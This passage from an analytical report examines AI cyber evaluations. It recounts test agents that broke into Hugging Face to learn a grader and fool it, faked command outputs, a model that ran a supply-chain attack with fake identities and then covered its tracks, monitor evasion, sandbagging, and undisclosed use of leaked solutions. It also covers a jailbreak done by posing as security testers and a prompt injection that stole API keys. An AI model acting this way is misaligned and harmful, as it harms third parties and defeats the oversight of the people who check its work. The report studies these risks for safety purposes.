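| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models and datasets. The company later traced 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management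 Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face noticed the attack about a week before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. An AI system that sorts security alerts had picked out the pattern. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial models. Unlike the attacking agents, these models were running with the safeguards described in the previous section, which blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

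OpenAI used the two-week training pause that followed to isolate its research systems more strictly, extend its monitoring and raise its alignment requirements. It also stopped all use of the research model. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The intrusion partly answers the main objection to AISI's cyber ranges, which is that nobody defends them, because the agents spent more than two days inside the systems of a real company with real monitoring, Hugging Face. OpenAI goes further and counts this as a successful attack on "hardened production environments". Hugging Face's account gives some reason to doubt this. The agents got in through a feature that processes datasets uploaded by users, with credentials that other people had left exposed online. The attack also ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious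 one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its earlier response was slower. Hundreds of agents took part, so the incident shows what a large group with a very large token budget can do and is weaker evidence about a single agent.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, was that its models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A fuller explanation came from two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

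Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym describes a second check, on whether the exploit used the intended flaw, and the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts for this. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

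OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents harmed Hugging Face as a side effect of cheating on a test.

Impossible tasks contributed a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

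(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Agents with higher reasoning effort were also more likely to join the board. Persistence improves a model's score on a long cyber task, but it also gives the model more time to consider routes that nobody intended.

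Training had probably strengthened this behavior. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases of reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program it could test but not see. It exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

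Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then continued when another agent posted "GO" on the board. A small minority refused to take part, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." METR looked at 533 agents that had already been using the board for some time and found that more than 90% joined the attack, some only briefly.

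The agents also experimented with deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found commands whose recorded output was fake. All of these were small tests of the method, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, not people, but a false record could also mislead a human investigator. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

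OpenAI argues that its released products are much safer than the setup in this test. It found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. It also found that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so this second result is good evidence that it would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different form of attack.

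### The attack on an open-source project

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running seven models on two cyber ranges with internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. When it reviewed all 122 runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

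| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. These figures probably overstate the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

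That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install or build on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. However, AISI considers that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

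This case is less alarming than the one at OpenAI in one respect, because AISI had deliberately provided the internet access and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. It is worse in another, because OpenAI's agents mostly attacked machines, whereas this one tried to manipulate people even though nothing in its instructions called for deception.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task to solve the range. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the range as intended, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

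Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed, on the day AISI published its findings, that OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise third parties in July. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. This is unlikely for the largest incident, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published it before anyone outside OpenAI, and apparently before anyone inside it, knew where the attack came from. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and its disclosure embarrassed it.

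### Whether Mythos 5 knew the target was real

In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was acting in a fictional scenario. This affects how worrying the incident is, because a model that attacks a real system it believes is fictional has made a factual mistake, and better labelling of tests might prevent a repeat.

The agent's conduct doesn't show whether it believed the situation was real. It created fake identities and covered its tracks when someone challenged it, which suggests that it expected real people to react. But a model that believed it was in a fictional exercise might do the same, since deceiving the characters could seem like part of the task. AISI's early findings were mixed, but included signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

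On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a further study of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. By using the term "alignment failures", AISI attributed part of the problem to the model and not only to its own permissive set-up.

### Two tests of Astra with opposite results

OpenAI and AISI both built simulations to test whether newer models would do the same. OpenAI placed off-limits decoys in the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so a model could either work on its task or go after a decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried to reach them, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it was not simply giving up.

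In a second test, OpenAI started the model just after an automatic reviewer had refused one of its actions. A model failed if it retried something similar or exploited a weakness in the set-up to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it.

AISI's simulation, published on 28 September, covered supply-chain attacks like the one in its own incident. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, also describes independent tests in which Astra exceeded its permitted scope.

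Chance could explain the difference if OpenAI ran only a few tests. If Astra went for the decoys in 10% of runs on average (an assumed figure), it would have about a 7% chance of avoiding them in all of 25 independent runs, and about a 0.5% chance in all of 50. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of runs, so chance cannot be ruled out.

But Astra may also have behaved differently in the two settings for several reasons. OpenAI modelled its decoy test on the Hugging Face incident, and it had spent the weeks before Astra's release working on that kind of failure. It amended the Astra card on 9 September to clarify how the test relates to the model's training, and to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI's alignment work on Astra also concentrated on making it respect explicit restrictions. In AISI's original incident, nobody had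 given the agents any restrictions on what they did online. If the simulation also lacked such restrictions, a model could obey every stated rule and still attack an outsider. Greater skill may matter too, since a weaker model may not think of a supply-chain attack, or may fail before its actions count as one.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI describes the model as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but Astra did worse than its predecessors in AISI's simulation. These findings can both be true, because a model can do better on average and still do worse in one test. If Sol had attacked in 5% of AISI's cases and Astra in 10% (both invented figures), Sol's average rate over the two tests would be about 31% and Astra's 5%. Such an average depends on which situations the tester includes, and nobody knows how often each kind will arise in real use.

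Both results can therefore be correct. OpenAI's result is good evidence that the company fixed the behaviour it had seen, and AISI's that the fix did not extend to all similar behaviour. AISI's result is more relevant for judging an unfamiliar situation.

### A second route to cyber harm

These incidents changed what a cyber assessment has to cover. For Astra, OpenAI set out two routes to severe harm, one in which a malicious person uses the model and one in which the model takes unauthorised action because it is misaligned. In 2025, the *Preparedness Framework* already required protections against misalignment for models with High cyber ability, but as a precaution against something that had not yet happened on this scale.

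The second route needs different safeguards. Vetting users does not prevent it, and a classifier that looks for malicious requests may miss it because the user's request is innocent. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in the released product. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. For developers using the API, the task ends.

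This monitoring depends partly on the model writing its intentions in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when it had instructed them to try. It saw no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote very openly about their plans in their reasoning, which made the investigation possible. Monitoring will work less well on a model that can do the same things with less written reasoning.

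Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk that its models cause serious harm by acting against the company's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Because the scale is verbal, this one-step rise shows the direction of the change more clearly than its size.

The second route also makes capability testing more dangerous. To measure what a model can do, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it a difficult goal and encourage it to persist. Both July incidents happened under those conditions. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access case by case, and it wants containment that works even if the model tries to get out. These restrictions make tests less realistic, because a human attacker can download tools and look things up. A model tested in a sealed environment may therefore seem less capable than it would be when used by an attacker.

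## Trials with human users and recorded attacks

Tests of a model on its own also leave out the attacker who would use it. A beginner may not know what to ask for or when an answer is wrong, while an expert can steer a model past a mistake that would end an automated run. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. The other evidence comes from records of real attacks, but these have no comparison group, so nobody can know what the same attackers would have managed without AI.

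### The RAND trial

Few researchers have run controlled trials of hacking with AI, and the trials are small. The most informative is by RAND, a non-profit research organisation that AISI commissioned to study attackers below expert level. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools and the other half none. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three chains of tasks covering network operations, attacks on an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

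AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If we assume that half the participants were novices (about 39 with AI and 39 without) and that 40% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain, the 95% confidence interval around an 18-point gain would run from about −4 to +40 points. That range is compatible with both no uplift for novices and a large one. The trial would have needed about 117 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 18 points.

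The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but did not help equally with every later task. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The speed comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so it loses some of the benefit of randomisation. If AI helped weaker novices to finish, their slow times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

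Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those participants, or about one in five AI users, lost time because they needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, so someone using a model without safeguards might gain more.

### From chatbots to agents

The participants used their models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the attack themselves. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which can carry out an attack itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. People in the original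 trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

This was a test of the model, not a second trial with novices. But when an agent can do the entire task, the user's skill matters much less, so the agent's success rate is a reasonable estimate of what a beginner could achieve with it. On the harder chains, uplift may therefore have gone from almost nothing to very large within months. A beginner would still have to install the agent and get it to cooperate, and a real target might have defenders. In one run, the agent also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

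The NeuroGrid hacking contest was a larger but less controlled comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges over 72 hours. People supervised the agents, and the AI teams completed significantly more challenges. However, the organisers did not randomly assign which teams used AI, so teams able to set up a hacking agent may have been stronger to begin with.

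*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams in NeuroGrid gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. RAND, by contrast, estimated larger gains for novices. This may be because RAND's novices only had to ask a chatbot questions, while NeuroGrid's teams had to manage agents. Neither result is strong enough to show who benefits most.

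AI also helps defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) studied 34 people looking for phishing emails and 24 looking for network intrusions. With a language model's help, the first group raised fewer false alarms and the second missed fewer attacks. A trial that includes only attackers cannot measure how much these gains offset what attackers gain from AI.

None of the cyber tests described above from the Astra and Mythos 5.1 cards is a trial with human users. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report uplift. But a trial takes months, and RAND's follow-up made its results look dated four weeks after publication.

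### The campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic published the best-known account of an AI-assisted attack in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic found that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

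The group built a system that connected Claude Code to open-source security testing tools, so that it could run attacks as well as suggest them. They got past its safeguards by pretending to be a security company doing defensive tests. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), Claude then did the reconnaissance, exploited systems, moved through networks and decided which data to collect. They write that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

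Some security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Dan Tentler questioned why attackers would get so much more out of these models than legitimate security testers did. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can search for.

Tentler's objection is weaker now, because only months later RAND got an ordinary coding agent to complete whole attack chains with simple prompts. Beaumont's still matters, since without such traces outsiders could not confirm how many victims there were or how much Claude had contributed. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. It could measure commands, hours or stages of the attack, and the remaining 10 to 20% may include the most important decisions.

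### What banned users asked for

GTG-1002 was an extreme case. Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
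| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation, especially writing malicious code and hiding it. The Astra and Mythos 5.1 cards have no scores for writing malware, even though it is one of the most common kinds of misuse in Anthropic's data.

The shares may not hold for attackers in general, because Anthropic selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and its detection systems may flag a request for malware more easily than an ambiguous command inside a network.

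Anthropic also gave each user a risk score based on the threat they posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have caused some of the rise. They also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help during live operations, which would be a change in behaviour rather than in detection.

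### Four campaigns from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

| Attacker | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Set up phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems, stole credentials and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Chose each target and refined the automated workflows |
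| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Explored victims' systems, wrote and ran scripts, and extracted data | Set broad goals and extorted the victims |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Searched security products for flaws, built and tested exploits, and mapped foreign government networks | Designed the workflows and took a direct part in intrusions in China |
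| One French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) | Helped build an exploit, surveyed targets and reviewed code | Pursued European political organisations and published stolen personal data |

One person or a small group could do a striking amount of work. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One ShinyHunters affiliate took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic believes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is an informed judgement, but nobody compared these campaigns with attacks carried out without AI.

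The attackers mostly used old methods, such as stealing passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched devices. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also found that greater AI autonomy did not always mean greater harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

The Russian group had its AI agents check whether security products detected the group's malware and change the code until the products no longer detected it. Evasion tests may lack this feedback. Tests without it could underestimate what an organised attacker gets from the same model. Anthropic writes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can write new detections.

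Outsiders can check more of this than they could in November 2025. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the cases, and in July Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi. But Anthropic had to rely on the attackers' claims for some details, including that they could control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes.

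OpenAI has published less about hacking than Anthropic has, but that is not evidence that hackers use ChatGPT less than Claude. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts, apparently run by Russian-speaking criminals, that were used to develop remote-access malware and password stealers (*Cyber Operation*, 2025). IT Brew (2025) reported that the company saw no evidence at the time that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), deals mainly with scams and influence operations. Its August and October reports also concerned influence operations (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026; Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

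### Zero-days found with AI

Google has come closest to confirming that criminals used AI to find a zero-day. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a popular open-source administration tool. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, so they still needed valid login details. Google reported the flaw to the developer and may have stopped the attack before it began.

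Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, though it does not believe the model was Gemini. The script had tutorial-like comments, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity score, which are good evidence that a model wrote the code but don't do much to show who found the flaw. To infer that a model helped find it, Google relies more on the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors, while language models are relatively good at noticing them. A person could also have found it, so the evidence for AI discovery is weaker than the evidence for AI authorship.

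Anthropic's accounts of two of its September cases leave a similar gap. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress to break into at least four sites. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit, but Anthropic does not state who discovered the flaw. The Chinese-speaking group's automated research found unknown flaws in a security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. The group also tried to break into government organisations through other kinds of devices it had studied, but Anthropic does not report that any of these attempts succeeded through a zero-day.

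The better-documented case is the July incident at OpenAI, in which agents used zero-days with no human attacker directing them. It shows that models can use zero-days against a working system, but not that criminals have used models this way.

In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to run what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that no human took part in turning security patches into exploits. The exploits therefore target N-days, and attackers have begun to automate the work that Anthropic timed in its patch experiments.

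The tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. This supports the earlier objection to testing on undefended ranges, though the traces are little help if an organisation loses its data before anyone reads the alert.

### A caution from the Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how easily AI can get too much credit for an attack. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation found that the attackers spent months preparing, including by holding sham job interviews, and also hijacked an AI tool.

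In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that hijacking Binance's AI tool was the only new element of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is evidence about the danger of giving AI tools access to valuable systems, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well models can hack.

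Even that element had a precedent in a case described in Anthropic's September report. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated test system that made it reveal its API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service. The criminal then used the stolen keys to run further attacks and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. A headline about an "AI attack" could refer to this kind of theft, to a model that wrote the malware, or to an agent that conducted the whole intrusion, and each has different implications for a system card.

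### How far open-weight models lag

Anthropic and OpenAI could ban the users described above because they depended on the companies' servers, but a ban can't stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights and runs it elsewhere. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

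The lower figure comes from AISI's narrow tasks and the higher one from its simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

The lag gives defenders time. While only closed models have a new ability, the developer can monitor its use, block requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Once an equally capable model is available for download, nobody can recall the copies, and users can often remove its trained refusals. AISI hardly needed to remove them from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times.

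AISI warns against using its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months to predict when open models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both tested in April. That calculation would give a date between August and November 2026. But those two models made unusually large jumps, and a lag measured before the jumps does not show how soon open models will repeat them. A model may also catch up on puzzles well before it can sustain a long attack, as GLM-5.2's results suggest.

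Attackers can avoid controls without using open models. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners were billed for it and the activity looked like theirs. Anthropic could still see the requests and eventually stop them, which would have been impossible with a downloaded model.

### What the records miss

Developers can report only the attacks they notice. AISI once directed AI agents at a test copy of its own systems with the same defences, and one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity. A company relying on such a product might never learn of a similar intrusion. Investigators who do find a break-in usually see the commands and files left behind, and it can be hard to tell from these whether a person or a model was in control.

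Each developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI notes that attackers may use several models at different points. If someone plans an attack with one company's model and carries it out with a downloaded one, the first company may see only a few harmless-looking questions. Google can also draw on its security division's investigations of break-ins, which may explain why it could describe an exploit written with another developer's model.

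Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse, so they probably make the average attacker look more sophisticated than he is. Missed cases could make attackers look less sophisticated, because those who avoid detection are likely to be more careful than those who get caught. RAND's researchers propose a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which would help correct for selective publication but not for missed cases.

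## Sources of error in the test scores

No test draws out everything a model can do, so evaluators miss some of its abilities. Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. A score that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while a score that is too high usually only wastes time and money and frustrates some customers.

### Why developers call their results a lower bound

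Elicitation means the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget that evaluators use to try to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI tried several prompts and harnesses on GPT-6 Astra but still describes its results as a lower bound, because further training, longer runs or different software might reveal more capability. *Section 3* also describes the results of Mythos Preview as a lower bound. That model was still making progress when it reached its token limit.

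A test score can be called a "lower bound" because more effort to draw out the model's abilities might have raised it. But contamination can make a score too high, and success on a network without defenders may not carry over to a defended one. A score is therefore a minimum only for the same kind of task under the same conditions, and only if the model solved the task as intended.

Scores depend a good deal on how evaluators count attempts. In its June card, Anthropic reported ExploitBench results for four models both as the average number of capabilities per attempt (converted here to a share of the 16) and as the share each model demonstrated across three attempts.

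| Model | Average per attempt | Combined over three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 62% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 34% |

OpenAI combines five attempts, which raises the score further. Prompting Mythos 5 to keep trying raised its average only from 10.44 capabilities to 10.75. Kang and colleagues got a far larger improvement from open-weight models with a similar prompt and a much larger budget. Because the gains differ this much, evaluators cannot correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed amount to every score.

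### Refusals and helpful-only models

Safeguards can change a score more than any of these choices. When OpenAI asked Astra for a set of proof-of-concept exploits, it completed 2.4% of the requests with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access version for vetted defenders. Someone who tested Astra only with standard access might have concluded that it can barely write exploits.

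The biology part of the same card shows that a model's score can fall above or below a threshold depending on how refusals are counted. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. That is an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. Leaving out the refused questions, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does in its own tests, would give about 86%, but this is a fair estimate only if those questions were no harder than the others. OpenAI publishes no such adjustment for its cyber benchmarks.

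Testing a helpful-only model avoids errors caused by refusals, but both companies use one mainly for biology. In its cyber tests, Anthropic switched off only the external safeguards of Mythos 5.1, so the model could still refuse tasks as it had learned to in training. Refusals can't have mattered much on Firefox 147, where the model succeeded in 98% of attempts, but they could have lowered its scores on harder tests.

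Removing a model's refusals does not always raise its score. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version did slightly better. OpenAI reported the higher of the two results for the protein test, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a model.

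### What ten runs can show

A success rate from a few runs is a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with it. For a success rate *p* in *n* runs, the Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula works badly for small samples. With 2 successes in 10, for example, it gives a range that starts below zero.

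In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The Wilson intervals are about 11% to 60% and 6% to 51%, so these results don't show which model is better. Five successes can't be split more evenly than 3 and 2. The gap was wider in May, at 6 and 3, but if the models were equally good and had nine successes in total, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time.

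AISI would need about 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 20%. At the $85 per run it reported for Opus 4.6, these would cost about $25,000 per model. A large developer could easily afford this, though the runs would also take time.

A small sample is enough to distinguish two models when their success rates differ greatly. On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1. The confidence intervals for their success rates are about 27% to 65% and 1% to 22%, respectively. The intervals do not overlap, so Astra's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

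Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges from Irregular, but a true success rate of up to about 35% (the one-sided 95% limit) is still plausible if the seven are a random sample of such challenges. They probably aren't, since Irregular selected them, and seven other Elite challenges could be easier or harder.

Chance can make a score too high or too low. The top score in a noisy comparison is more likely to be too high, because chance probably helped raise it to first place.

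### Grading errors

The public grader for SEC-bench Pro had a fault that limited how high models could score, so it could hide a model's ability. OpenAI fixed this and reported its improved method to the benchmark's maintainer, but it gives no error rate for the AI agent that now helps with the grading.

Graders can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones, which can make the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A model that solves 90% of the tasks would score 81.5%, while one that solves 5% would score 9.25%, almost twice its true rate.

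When a model grades itself, as in Anthropic's ExploitGym tests, it may also be lenient. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gives better marks to transcripts when told that Claude wrote them, but the difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the test was about unacceptable behaviour rather than exploits.

Shortcuts inflate scores when the grader checks only the final answer. In coding tasks where Anthropic had left the solution in the files, Mythos 5.1 used it 70.1% of the time without telling the user. OpenAI found a similar leak in a biology test it gave Astra. The model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target without being told how many were correct, but the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". Some unfinished versions of Astra worked out from this that there was exactly one correct protein. The leak did not inflate the published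 result, since Astra scored zero, but it contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

Ordinary mistakes can also make scores wrong. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly.

### Whether a model could hide its ability

All these errors can occur even when the model is trying to succeed. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, would make a dangerous model look safe.

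OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when instructed to. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. On internal coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

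These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and they do not come from hacking benchmarks. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored but did not tell it to evade the monitor, Astra did not hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions.

Neither the Astra card nor the Mythos 5.1 card reports a model sandbagging on a cyber test without being told to. Anthropic had an AI grader check 300 randomly chosen transcripts from Mythos 5.1's automated cyber tests for signs of sandbagging, and it rated none of them above 1 out of 10. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had reported the same for Mythos 5 and later did so for Opus 5. But *Overview*, an online summary of the card for Mythos Preview, lists one case of apparent sandbagging by that earlier model.

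The grader found no sandbagging in 300 transcripts. If it recognises every case, sandbagging probably occurs in less than 1% of such transcripts. Astra's results are a reason to doubt that the grader recognises every case, although they come from a different model and monitor. Anthropic calls its check lightweight, and describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

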